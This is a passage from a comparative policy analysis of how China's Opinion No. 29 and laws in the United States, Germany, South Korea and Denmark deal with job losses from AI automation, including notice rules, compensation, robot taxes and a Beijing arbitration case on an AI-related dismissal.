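Chinese experts came to worry about jobs only recently. In what Sheehan calls very unscientific surveys, about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy ranked seven risks of AI. They ranked the effect on employment sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Several influential policy advisers independently told Sheehan that the public outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan in 2024 had changed official thinking.

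Within a few months, the AI Plus sentence led to more specific guidance. A group that writes standards on AI's social impact finalised a national standard with guidance on how to assess the employment effects of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Sheehan describes the guidance as very high-level, and firms do not have to follow it, but it could be a first step towards binding rules. Chinese regulators first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021, hardly enforced the rule, and then refined it through several regulations and standards, completing it in 2025. If employment assessments follow the same path, binding rules might arrive around the end of the decade.

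Other documents from this period describe the problem more than they address it. The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warned of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The first version, a year earlier, had mentioned only changes in "traditional views on employment". *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a document on AI and jobs. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the government issued in March, called for a comprehensive response to the effect of new technologies on employment and for a system to evaluate "high-quality and full employment".

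In June 2026, the State Council followed with a more detailed employment-first plan for the same five years, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026). Its bottom line is that no risk of large-scale unemployment (规模性失业) should arise, but it gives no threshold for that term. The closest it comes is a 5.5 percent ceiling on the average surveyed urban unemployment rate, which Caixin Global (2026) lists among the plan's benchmarks. The rate averaged 5.2 percent in 2025, so the ceiling leaves room for a rise of only 0.3 percentage points. But the urban rate also falls when jobless people leave the cities, because it no longer counts migrants who lose factory jobs and return to their villages, as the Guangdong officials expected them to do.

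China's previous five-year plan required more than 55 million new urban jobs. The new plan drops that kind of target and sets a goal for labour productivity to grow faster than GDP. Output equals workers times output per worker, so if productivity grows faster than output, total employment must shrink. If GDP grew by 4.5 percent a year and productivity by 5 percent, employment would shrink by about 0.5 percent a year. Because China's working-age population is falling, employment can shrink somewhat without unemployment rising. The government has in effect promised to limit unemployment, which it can do while allowing a good deal of automation.

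One of the plan's firmest promises is that officials must ensure at least one person finds work in every household where nobody has a job. This protects a family from losing all its earnings, but if both parents lose their jobs to software, it guarantees work for only one of them.

The plan also tells officials to be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce employment, and to treat the number of jobs an investment project creates as an important consideration. Ouyang Jun, a professor, told Caixin Global that this was a "very significant signal" but warned that it could conflict with other goals. The plan tells state-owned companies to take the lead in keeping up recruitment, and allows local governments "that have the means" (有条件) to set up reserve funds for employment risks. Poor inland areas, to which many displaced migrants would return, are the least likely to have such funds.

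Huang, in *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, quotes Nie Riming of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, who called the measures comprehensive but added that "employment is ultimately a growth issue". On this view, officials cannot keep unemployment down without economic growth, however carefully they assess projects. The plan came out after a month in which investment and retail sales fell.

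In July the labour ministry added its own targets, which include helping 25 million unemployed urban workers into new jobs by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China targets stable employment, enhanced social security in next five years* (2026). 每经网's *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026) reports that four agencies, including the labour ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planner, also called for faster work on a system to assess AI's effect on employment. The standard with guidance on such assessments had by then existed for well over half a year.

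### Opinion No. 29 clause by clause

The General Office of the State Council completed *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), or Opinion No. 29, on 16 October and published it on 23 October. The labour ministry had promised the document in January. The General Office addressed it to provincial governments and central ministries, so it places no direct obligations on employers.

An opinion of this kind ranks below both laws and administrative regulations. The legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026), in *人工智能就业风险审查*, explains that such an opinion guides officials, steers public resources and may influence judges. It sets no penalties, so its force depends on whether higher officials follow up and on its choice of verbs, which Chinese officials read closely. An instruction to "establish" (建立) something is stronger than one to "encourage" (鼓励) or "guide" (引导) others to do it, and instructions to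 "explore" (探索) or "research" (研究) it are weaker still.

**Item 6** contains the main restraint on deployment. It orders officials to promote AI first in jobs where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, they must manage its scope, intensity and pace "steadily and prudently" (稳慎) and reduce the impact on workers as far as possible. Neither order includes a number, so an official could comply by delaying a project for a year or by adding a paragraph about jobs to a report. Officials can also slow deployment only through what they control, such as licences, subsidies, public contracts and state-owned companies. They may never hear about a private firm buying software for its accounts department.

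In the same item, the General Office encourages firms to explore setting up an unemployment buffer period. "Encourage" and "explore" are two of the weaker verbs. Under the proposal, firms that introduce AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. 新京报's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), an explainer from a Beijing newspaper, notes that the document sets no national length or wage for the period.

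The explainer describes a woman in Guangdong, surnamed Guo, who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. At first Guo corrected AI drafts, but the company later gave the whole job to AI to save money. She negotiated one more month of work while she looked for another job. Existing law already provides about as much in some cases, since Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law requires an employer that dismisses a worker on certain grounds to give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wages. Adopting AI is not in itself one of those grounds, and tribunals in several cities have ruled against employers who treated it as one. A buffer period would add to workers' protection only if it lasted longer than a month or came with training and real vacancies.

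If the employer granted three months on full pay after the software took over the work, the clerk who earned 1,000 a month, searched for six months and then earned 800 would miss only three months' wages, assuming the clerk could search just as well during that time. The employer would bear 3,000 of the total loss of 10,800, before any severance or insurance. The clerk would still lose 4,800 from two years of lower pay, unless the help with moving to another job led to better-paid work.

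**Item 7** orders officials to establish a mechanism for assessing employment risk. It has the most practical potential of the 18 items because it adds the assessment to a review that projects must already go through. But the assessment is firmly required only for AI projects "in the field of market access" that may cause a relatively large shock to employment. Market access rules determine which businesses may enter an activity and on what conditions. A company seeking to run driverless taxis could fall under the requirement, while an insurer that replaces claims staff with its own software probably would not. Officials are to assess all other projects "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际), which leaves the decision to them.

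The General Office did not define a large shock or list the industries concerned. The only response it specified to a bad assessment result is for the relevant departments to coordinate support for workers who have to change jobs. An assessment might therefore lead to a training course but no change to the project. 新京报 cautions against reading the item as a new approval requirement for every AI project.

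**Item 12** covers people who have already lost out. Officials must offer eligible workers career guidance, training, job referrals and help with starting a business, and must pay unemployment benefits to insured workers on time and in full. Both duties come with the phrase "in accordance with regulations" (按规定), so neither creates a new entitlement. The item may still help workers whose local insurance office pays late or too little. People without insurance and graduates who never found a first job get no money under it.

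This last gap may be large. Bao Chunlei of the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security told the Beijing News (新京报) that AI currently replaces tasks more than whole jobs, and that firms may respond by freezing recruitment or creating fewer posts. Nobody receives notice when a company stops hiring. The buffer period and unemployment insurance protect people who have jobs, but a hiring freeze hurts young people and the parents who support them.

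**Item 14** covers gig workers and others without a regular employer. The General Office encourages them to join the urban employees' pension scheme and orders an expansion of pilot programmes that insure platform workers against injuries. These measures help with old age and accidents but not with losing work to a machine, so a food courier replaced by a delivery robot would get no replacement income from them. The item ends with a call to use the gains from AI to protect jobs and improve people's lives, without specifying a tax, a fund or a share.

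**Item 15**, on improving income distribution, is mostly about paying skilled people more. Officials are to guide firms towards pay systems suited to AI staff, improve incentives for high-level talent, and apply guidance on minimum pay for skilled workers. Firms are also encouraged to invest in AI tools and open-source projects that serve the public, so that more workers can benefit from them. None of this moves money from the owners of AI to the people it displaces, and higher pay for AI specialists could widen the gap between them and displaced workers.

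The table sorts the main measures by how strongly they are worded. "Ordered" means that officials have been told to act, even if they can largely choose how.

| Measure in Opinion No. 29 | Strength of wording | Who has to act | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote AI first where labour is short or work is dangerous (item 6) | Ordered | Officials | None named |
| Manage scope, intensity and pace in labour-intensive industries (item 6) | Ordered, without a limit or test | Officials | None named |
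| Unemployment buffer period (item 6) | Encouraged, and only to be explored | Employers | None named |
| Risk assessment for market-access projects that may cause large job losses (item 7) | Ordered, without a threshold | Reviewing officials | None named |
| Risk assessment for other AI projects (item 7) | Ordered in light of local conditions | Officials | None named |
| Guidance, training and job referrals (item 12) | Ordered for eligible workers | Officials | Existing schemes |
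| Unemployment benefits for insured workers (item 12) | Ordered under existing rules | Insurance offices | Unemployment insurance fund |
| Better labour protection where people work alongside AI (item 13) | To be studied, apart from enforcing existing rights | Officials and researchers | None named |
| Pensions for gig and other flexible workers (item 14) | Encouraged | Workers | Contributions |
| Wider injury-insurance pilots for platform workers (item 14) | Ordered | Officials | None named |
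| Pay systems that reward AI and other skills (item 15) | Firms guided, with some orders to officials | Employers and officials | Employers' wage budgets |

The document gives no sums in yuan, and most of the funding sources it names support AI companies. Item 1 gives eligible AI companies access to special loans for firms that keep or add jobs, and item 3 directs two state investment funds towards AI businesses. A digest accompanying Zhang and Fan's article notes that the funding for buffer periods, retraining and income support remains unspecified.

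Some funding is available outside No. 29. The June plan allows officials to use employment subsidies and the unemployment insurance fund for training, and sets a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year, according to Zhang Ying. It also aims to bring another 6 million people into unemployment insurance by 2030. Employers that avoid layoffs can already get back part of their unemployment insurance contributions. These are general programmes, so displaced workers share them with graduates, migrants and other jobseekers.

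### What companies and local governments have done

Since the buffer period is voluntary, its value depends on what employers choose to do. JD.com, a large and rich online retailer, is one example of what an employer can offer. In June 2026 it announced a plan to send 700,000 front-line workers, such as couriers, to more than 120 vocational schools in batches to learn to maintain and repair robots. But Zhang Ying reports that robot maintenance would provide only about 10,000 jobs, enough for roughly 1.4 percent of those trained. JD.com would pay for the courses, but most of the workers would still have to find other work. More encouragingly, the company says it has moved several thousand customer-service staff into new roles over two years, with some now training the chatbots that answer customers.

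Zhang Ying doubts that less profitable firms could copy JD.com. Zhang also argues that automation has external costs, which a firm causes but does not pay, such as workers' search for new jobs and their loss of skills. On this reading, a firm that offers a buffer period is paying costs it was already responsible for. The argument resembles Beraja and Zorzi's case for taxing automation, but a tax applies to every firm, while a voluntary buffer period puts the firms that offer it at a disadvantage against competitors that dismiss workers at once.

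Some local governments acted before the General Office. In September 2026, Jiangsu province listed a buffer period and a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries among measures to explore. A minimum rate would be much stricter than anything in No. 29, because it would cap the share of work that machines could do. However, Jiangsu has not published a figure, and 新京报 stresses that the idea is still exploratory.

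By the end of November 2025, Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed 13 major projects for their effect on employment. The procedure follows a 2024 central instruction to assess job creation and unemployment risk when deciding on major policies and projects, so it was not designed for AI. The developer seeking approval first submits its own assessment, and the county's labour officials then carry out theirs, calling in outside experts if necessary. Zhang Ying warns that assessments will miss real cuts in staffing if they depend on what firms choose to declare.

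China does not appear to have issued national rules filling in the details of No. 29 by mid-November. Zhang Ying expects the labour ministry, the planning commission and local governments to write them within one or two years, and advises firms to start keeping records of how their AI projects affect jobs. Until then, employers cannot know how long a buffer period should last, and officials cannot know how many lost jobs count as a large shock.

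The sequence of documents is weak evidence about some of the models' predictions. Yang and Zhao's account of rapid policy corrections and the illustration with a sudden penalty suggest that a growth-based government would change course abruptly. On paper, Chinese policy has changed in small steps, from one sentence in August 2025 to a voluntary standard, a set of goals and then a document with 18 tasks. AI Plus remained in force throughout, and the first of those tasks is to carry it out in depth. This looks more like a response to a political penalty that rises gradually. But the steps so far are mostly words, and officials could also be preparing for a sudden crisis. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, takes this view in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), describing No. 29 as a forward-looking attempt to prevent a huge short-term shock to the labour market.

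Other Chinese commentary presents protecting workers as a way to keep deploying AI. A Renmin University professor writes in *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a commentary in China Education Daily, that slowing job displacement does not mean pausing AI development. The professor argues that unrestricted displacement would cause more unemployment than society could bear and provoke great resistance to development.

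### Welfarism and the limits on compensation

Xi Jinping has spoken on principle against generous welfare, which a government could use to keep displaced workers calm while automating quickly. In a 2021 speech and a 2022 article in the party journal Seeking Truth, which Sheehan cites, he warned of the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". In the speech, he also criticised Latin American countries whose welfare systems had, in his words, created "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes".

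This objection does not rule out all compensation. Unemployment insurance can be seen as something workers have earned through their contributions, and training and job placement lead back to work. No. 29 offers displaced workers all three. A basic income, or long-term payments to people who cannot find work at their old wage, would be much harder to reconcile with Xi's position. Sheehan cites a March 2026 commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, that described lifelong learning and other education measures as "providing a safety net for workers", though none of them redistributed money.

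Training can help a worker find a job sooner or qualify for a better one, but it does not cover living expenses in the meantime. If the retrained worker earns less than before, the worker and the family bear the loss. This particularly affects people in their fifties with little education, who according to Nie often remain unemployed for a long time after a layoff. They have few working years left to benefit from a new skill.

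Hostility to welfare could also affect how fast China automates. If leaders will not risk mass unemployment or pay many people who are out of work, they have to prevent some job losses or find other work for those affected. This may help explain why the restraint in item 6 is an order while income support is absent. It would also fit the illustration with gradual political costs, in which less compensation meant slower automation. But if officials don't enforce item 6, automation will proceed at full speed and workers will bear the loss.

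Xi's views may not be the only obstacle. Sheehan notes that part of the criticism is aimed at governments that spend beyond their means and raise expectations they cannot meet. This is a practical concern for China, which collects less tax per person than the rich democracies. It is unclear from the documents alone how much of the criticism reflects this concern and how much reflects a dislike of handouts. Sheehan also sees a harder, more ideological side to Xi's position, but accepts that Xi could change course.

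Chinese scholars continue to argue publicly for more support. The Renmin professor proposes exploring income support for workers in transition, along with special unemployment protection and re-employment subsidies. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University, quoted by Yicai Global, wants a basic safety net that gives people a stable income while they change jobs. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an institute under the planning commission, would rather prevent some job losses by regulating displacement that brings society no corresponding benefit. These proposals stay within what Xi's position allows, since they either tie payments to a temporary transition or avoid them. They would still need funding, and the simplest place to decide who pays would be the rules on the buffer period, which could assign the wage to the employer, the insurance fund or the local budget.

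## What laws and programmes in democracies require

Opinion No. 29 gives orders to Chinese officials but little more than suggestions to employers. Democracies usually place duties directly on employers, and workers can enforce many of them in court. These duties vary widely. A large American company can replace a whole department 60 days after giving written notice, while a German one may have to negotiate for months over the technology and then compensate the workers who lose their jobs.

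### Notice laws in the United States

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 is the main federal law on mass layoffs. California Workplace Law Blog's *Senate Bill 617 California Expands CalWARN Notice Requirements* (2025) notes that it applies to employers with at least 100 full-time employees. These employers must give 60 days' written notice before closing a site where 50 or more people work, or before laying off at least 50 people who make up a third of a site's staff. Layoffs of 500 or more people require notice whatever their share of the staff. The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. An employer that fails to give notice owes up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, but federal law does not require severance pay.

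The Act delays only the dismissals. A company can switch on the new software the day it sends the dismissal notices, and neither officials nor unions can use the Act to stop it. A company that cuts 40 jobs, or leaves posts empty as people quit, does not have to tell anyone.

New York's WARN Act requires 90 days' notice of most mass layoffs and closures (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that employers disclose when AI leads to a mass layoff and give the affected workers access to training (SHRM, *Proposed AI Disclosure Under New York's WARN Act*). Two months later the state's labour department added a checkbox to its layoff form for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, but the form does not require them to train anyone.

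More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in the year or so after New York added its AI checkbox, and none ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). AI may have caused none of these layoffs. But employers may also be unsure whether they have to answer, or whether AI has to be the only cause, because the legislature never amended the statute. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory.

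National figures cast doubt on the empty boxes. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which American employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. The count covers other firms and partly other months, but if even one in twenty of the New York companies had named AI, eight companies would have done so. Employers may see an advantage in mentioning AI to investors but not to a labour department.

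California has since passed a law requiring employers to disclose when automation causes layoffs. The state's WARN Act applies to sites with 75 or more employees and requires 60 days' notice before an employer lays off 50 people within 30 days. Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties where AI or other automation causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must label the notice as a technology displacement notice, give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, and describe the type of system and the tasks it will take over. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the notice period, thresholds and penalties stay the same. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date, but the enacted text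 does not specify one, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January.

Earlier versions of the bill were much stronger, as CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records. An early version would have required 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Displaced workers at companies with more than 100 staff would have had the first chance at other positions, and employers could not have discharged anyone during the notice period without good cause. Lawmakers shortened the notice period and then dropped the other protections. They kept for longer a requirement that companies report when they stop hiring for an occupation because of AI, but eventually replaced it with a government study due by January 2028. The reporting requirement would have covered the young people whom China's measures also miss. Chinese officials usually draft opinions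 out of public view, so outsiders would not know if they had weakened No. 29 in the same way.

According to Giella, Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, also requires employers to disclose in WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI.

Several stronger or broader measures remain proposals:

- New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, as The Post-Journal (2026) reports. Companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would report each year how many people AI had displaced and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026). Failing to report would cost $500 a day. Legislators were still urging Hochul to sign it in September, as *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI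 workforce legislation* (2026) shows, and Giella does not include it among the state laws in force or signed by early December.
- New York's proposed automation displacement protection act would go furthest. Affected workers at companies with 50 or more full-time staff would get 90 days of continued work or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. National Law Review adds that wilful violations could cost $10,000 a day, and that violators might lose state grants and tax incentives for five years.
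- In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Neither chamber has passed it.

California also has outright bans on replacing some workers with AI. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes laws signed in September 2026 that prevent California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public school staff and contractors to be human. Teachers and lecturers have strong unions, and the state's union federation sponsored SB 951. The restrictions seem to depend more on which workers are organised than on how many voters have threatened skills. This fits the vested-skills model poorly, though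 one state's laws are weak evidence.

### American compensation and taxes

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US programme, gave workers much more than notice. Congress created it in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports, and later extended it to many whose employers moved production abroad. Workers, unions or employers petitioned the Department of Labor, which investigated the cause of the layoffs. If the department certified the group, its workers could get paid training, income support beyond ordinary unemployment insurance while they trained, and help with the cost of moving for a job.

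Workers aged 50 or over who accepted lower pay could also receive wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. If the clerk whose pay fell from 1,000 to 800 a month were old enough to qualify, the clerk would get back 2,400 of the 4,800 lost over two years.

But a worker who lost a job to a robot had no claim, even if a neighbour had lost the same kind of job to imports and did. Congress let the authority to certify new groups lapse on 1 July 2022, so newly displaced workers of either kind have been unable to enter the programme. If it were revived for AI, officials would have the difficult task of deciding which layoffs AI had caused, and New York's experience suggests that employers will not volunteer this information.

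Unemployment insurance avoids this difficulty because eligibility does not depend on what caused a layoff. On 23 October 2026, the day the State Council's General Office published No. 29, Senate Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of worker and let benefits last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. The maximum is now usually 26 weeks. The rate has reached 8.5 percent only twice in the past four decades, after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. If AI replaced call-centre clerks while the rest of the economy did well, the clerks would not get the extra weeks.

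American tax rules encourage companies to buy machines. A 2025 law permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. They can deduct wages immediately too, so income tax treats machines and employees roughly alike. But employers also owe a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on wages, or $3,825 a year on a $50,000 salary, and they owe no comparable tax on a robot.

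In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labour, and about 5 percent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. They argue that this gap leads firms to automate some tasks that people could do as cheaply. Cutting taxes on labour to close it would require revenue from another source, because payroll taxes pay for pensions and health care for the old.

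### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council represents everyone who works there and is legally separate from the unions. Many workplaces never elect one, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have one.

Where a German workplace has a works council, the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to inform it in good time about planned technical systems and working methods and to discuss the consequences for staff. Parliament added AI to this provision in 2021. A council that has to assess an AI system can also call in an expert at the employer's expense, but none of these rules lets it refuse the system.

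A German works council has a veto over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts interpret this broadly, so the veto covers much of the ordinary office software that records who did what and when. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints an equal number of members, and a neutral chair has the casting vote. The Works Constitution Act sets no deadline, so an employer in a hurry has a reason to make concessions.

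However, the veto protects privacy and affects jobs only indirectly. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from allowing its staff to use ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts whose data the employer could not see. The rule requires consent for a program that logs every keystroke, even if it replaces nobody, but might not require it for one that replaces a hundred people without recording anything about anyone.

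The Act also requires a company with more than 20 employees entitled to vote to negotiate with the council before it makes large staff cuts or introduces fundamentally new working methods. The two sides first discuss whether, when and how the change should happen. The council cannot force a deal on these points, but an employer that goes ahead without seriously trying to reach one may owe compensation to the people it dismisses. The two sides also negotiate a social plan, which sets out severance pay and other help. The conciliation board can impose the terms of this plan, except at young companies and for smaller cuts that involve only dismissals.

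Many social plans start from half a month's pay for each year of service. Under that formula, the clerk earning 1,000 a month would get 5,000 after ten years, nearly half of the total loss of 10,800. A clerk with one year's service would get 500. German rules therefore shift much more of the loss to the employer for long-serving staff than for new staff.

European Union law adds a minimum that applies with or without a German works council, though councils make it easier to use. Under the 1998 directive on collective redundancies, an employer planning large layoffs must consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" and notify a public authority. The layoffs normally cannot take effect until 30 days after the notification, and governments may let the authority extend the wait to 60. The employer must also give the representatives and the authority its reasons in writing,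 so a European company that makes such layoffs because of AI is supposed to say so. New York has only a checkbox of doubtful legal force.

Newer EU rules on AI at work mostly concern AI that manages people. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk systems, such as software that ranks applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss. This duty was to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. A separate directive on platform work forbids platforms from leaving dismissals to an algorithm. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

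The European Parliament asked in December 2025 for a wider law on algorithmic management, including human control over decisions to hire and fire. Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, but the Commission scheduled a Quality Jobs Act for the end of 2026 that may address some of the same issues. None of these rules would prevent a human manager from replacing a whole accounts department with software.

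### South Korea and the idea of a robot tax

In August 2017 the South Korean government proposed to reduce a tax credit for companies that invested in equipment to raise productivity, including automation. Newspapers called the proposal the world's first robot tax. Large companies had been able to subtract 3 percent of such investment from their tax bill, and from 2018 they could subtract 1 percent. The rate for mid-sized companies fell from 5 to 3 percent, and small companies kept their rate of 7 percent.

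A large manufacturer that spent 1 billion won on robots lost 20 million won of its subsidy, or 2 percent of the price, and still received 10 million. This reduction was smaller than the automation tax that Lehr and Restrepo recommend, and the government still encouraged robots, though a little less than before. It did not give the money it saved to displaced workers.

The Korean government soon changed course. It temporarily raised the tax credits to 2, 5 and 10 percent in 2020, then merged them into a general credit for business investment in 2021. In 2025 it proposed adding AI to the strategic technologies that earn the most generous tax credits. Korea's elected government now uses tax policy to promote automation again.

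Actual taxes on robots have made little progress elsewhere. The European Parliament considered one in a draft report on robotics but left it out of the resolution it passed in February 2017. US Senator Bernie Sanders backed a robot tax in a Senate staff report in October 2025, but Congress has not adopted one. One obstacle is defining a robot. An industrial arm is easy to count, but tax officials would also have to decide whether a spreadsheet that saves an accountant two hours a week is a robot, and firms would relabel whatever was taxed. A lower tax credit for all equipment avoids the need for a definition, but it also discourages investment in machines that replace nobody.

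South Korean labour law has restrained employers more than the tax code has. A company that dismisses people for business reasons must show urgent need, try to avoid the dismissals, and notify and consult workers' representatives 50 days beforehand. It must also report larger layoffs to the labour ministry. Employees with at least a year of service receive about a month's pay for each year worked when they leave, whatever the reason.

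Workplaces with 30 or more staff must have a joint council of managers and workers, which discusses the introduction of new machinery, among other subjects, but cannot veto it. Unions gained some leverage in March 2026, when an amendment took effect that made it lawful to strike over business decisions that affect working conditions. A union can now argue that a plan to install robots is such a decision.

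### Flexicurity in Denmark

Denmark is the usual example of flexicurity. Employers there can dismiss workers fairly easily, and the state does little to preserve particular jobs, but it gives people who lose their jobs generous unemployment benefits and helps them find new work.

Dismissing workers in Denmark is easy only by the standards of continental Europe. After any trial period, white-collar employees are entitled to between one and six months' notice, depending on length of service, and those with at least 12 years' service also receive one to three months' severance pay. Many manual workers depend on collective agreements with shorter notice periods. A long-serving Danish office worker thus gets far more notice than American law provides, even when dismissed alone, though a newcomer may get less than New York's 90 days.

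In Denmark, no one can veto a company's automation project. Under an agreement between the national employers' and union confederations, companies with at least 35 employees must set up a cooperation committee if either management or employees want one. Managers must inform the committee about major new technology and its likely effects on staff. For collective redundancies, Denmark applies the EU directive, which requires employers to consult employees, notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days before the redundancies take effect.

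In Denmark, most of the protection comes after a worker loses a job. Members of an unemployment insurance fund who meet its conditions can draw benefits for up to two years. Membership is voluntary, but the state pays much of the cost. In return, claimants have to look for work, attend meetings and take part in training or job placements. Because benefits have a ceiling, they replace most of a low wage and much less of a high one. This design may suit factory automation better than AI, which Beraja and Zorzi expect to affect better-paid workers. In 2025 the government and several opposition parties also agreed to simplify the employment services, which support retraining, and cut their cost.

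### Next to China's written rules

The table compares the law in force and leaves out bills.

| Country | Who can delay an automation project | For how long | Who must be told | What compensation follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody, apart from bans in a few public jobs in California | Mass layoffs wait 60 days, or 90 in New York | Workers or their union, state and local officials | No severance by federal law; unemployment insurance |
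| Germany | The works council, if there is one, mainly over technology that can monitor staff | Until agreement or a ruling by the conciliation board; mass redundancies wait at least a month | The works council and the employment agency | A social plan for larger cuts; unemployment insurance |
| South Korea | Nobody by veto; unions can strike | Representatives get 50 days' notice of dismissals | Workers' representatives, and the ministry if cuts are large | About a month's pay per year of service; employment insurance |
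| Denmark | Nobody | Normally 30 days for mass redundancies, besides individual notice | The cooperation committee and the authorities | Insurance for up to two years; some severance for long service |
| China | Officials, where a project needs their approval or money | No period given | Reviewing officials, and workers before large layoffs | Severance under labour law; unemployment insurance |

The unemployment buffer period is weaker than any notice requirement in the four democracies because employers may ignore it. But China's Labour Contract Law does bind employers, requiring 30 days' notice to the union or all staff before a company lays off 20 people or a tenth of its workforce on economic grounds, which can include a major technological change. A company with 80 employees that dismisses 25 of them must give notice under Chinese law but not under the federal WARN Act. If a company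 with 800 employees dismisses 300 of them at one site, the WARN Act requires 60 days' notice, twice as long as Chinese law does. New York's proposed 90-day transition would be a compulsory version of the buffer period in which workers receive wages.

China goes further than the four democracies in requiring state review before approval. Under Opinion No. 29, officials must now assess job losses before they approve some market-access AI projects, and none of the democracies has a general rule of this kind. In German companies, the review is done by works councils, which can go to court if the employer leaves them out. They have reason to look closely because the affected workers elect them, whereas a Chinese official may have a growth target to meet and may not have to answer to displaced workers.

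China also steers automation more explicitly than the democracies do. Its officials have orders on which kinds of job to automate first and where to be cautious. The democracies steer mainly through tax, and rarely with jobs in mind. American companies can write off a machine in one year whether it does dangerous work or safe work, and South Korea made no such distinction when it weakened its incentive for a while. But California's rule that school staff must be human is stricter than any sentence in No. 29, because it names the jobs and officials cannot satisfy it by being "prudent".

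Governments are largely responsible for retraining in both systems. In China the duty falls on officials, while Denmark also requires claimants to take part. The US WARN Act does not require employers to train anyone. Since January 2026, Californian employers have had to say in layoff notices whether they will arrange services through the local workforce board, through someone else or not at all. They can lawfully decline, but those that choose to arrange services must do so within 30 days.

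What employers must pay dismissed workers varies just as widely. Chinese law requires severance, generally a month's pay for each year of service, in most dismissals that are not the worker's fault. This is stricter than American federal law, under which a company that gives proper notice owes nothing further. Danish employers pay modest severance, and the insurance system covers most of the cost. A Danish-style system would let Chinese companies automate quickly while the public budget covered more of the cost, but it would require long-lasting unemployment benefits, which Xi's warnings about welfarism make hard to defend. Denmark addresses that worry by making benefits conditional on job search and training.

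## Court and arbitration rulings on dismissal because of AI

Opinion No. 29 only encourages employers to grant an unemployment buffer period, but older Chinese law already makes many of them pay when they dismiss someone whose job AI has taken over. Workers in at least three Chinese cities have won disputes over such dismissals. The parties disagreed about whether the company could end one person's contract because of AI, and how much it then owed. No tribunal in these cases stopped the company from using AI.

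### The Liu case in Beijing

Liu joined a technology company on 1 July 2009 and collected map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to AI-led automated collection and closed the navigation department where he worked. It dismissed him on 26 December 2024, according to L&E Global's *China* (2026), a note from an alliance of employment law firms.

The company relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract when a "material change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Liu's old job had disappeared, so the dispute was over what counts as an objective change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), Beijing's High Court and its labour arbitration commission issued guidance on this in April 2024. The guidance limits the term to changes that nobody could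 foresee when signing the contract and that lie outside the employer's routine decisions and risks. A natural disaster would qualify, as would a change in the law that forces a company to move or stop production.

The arbitrators held that adopting AI was not an objective change, because the company had chosen it to compete and any business should expect its technology to change. They reasoned that the company had shifted an ordinary business risk onto Liu by dismissing him. The company also failed to prove that it had consulted him about changing his contract. Liu might therefore have won even if the arbitrators had accepted AI as an objective change, which makes the case slightly weaker as a ruling on AI.

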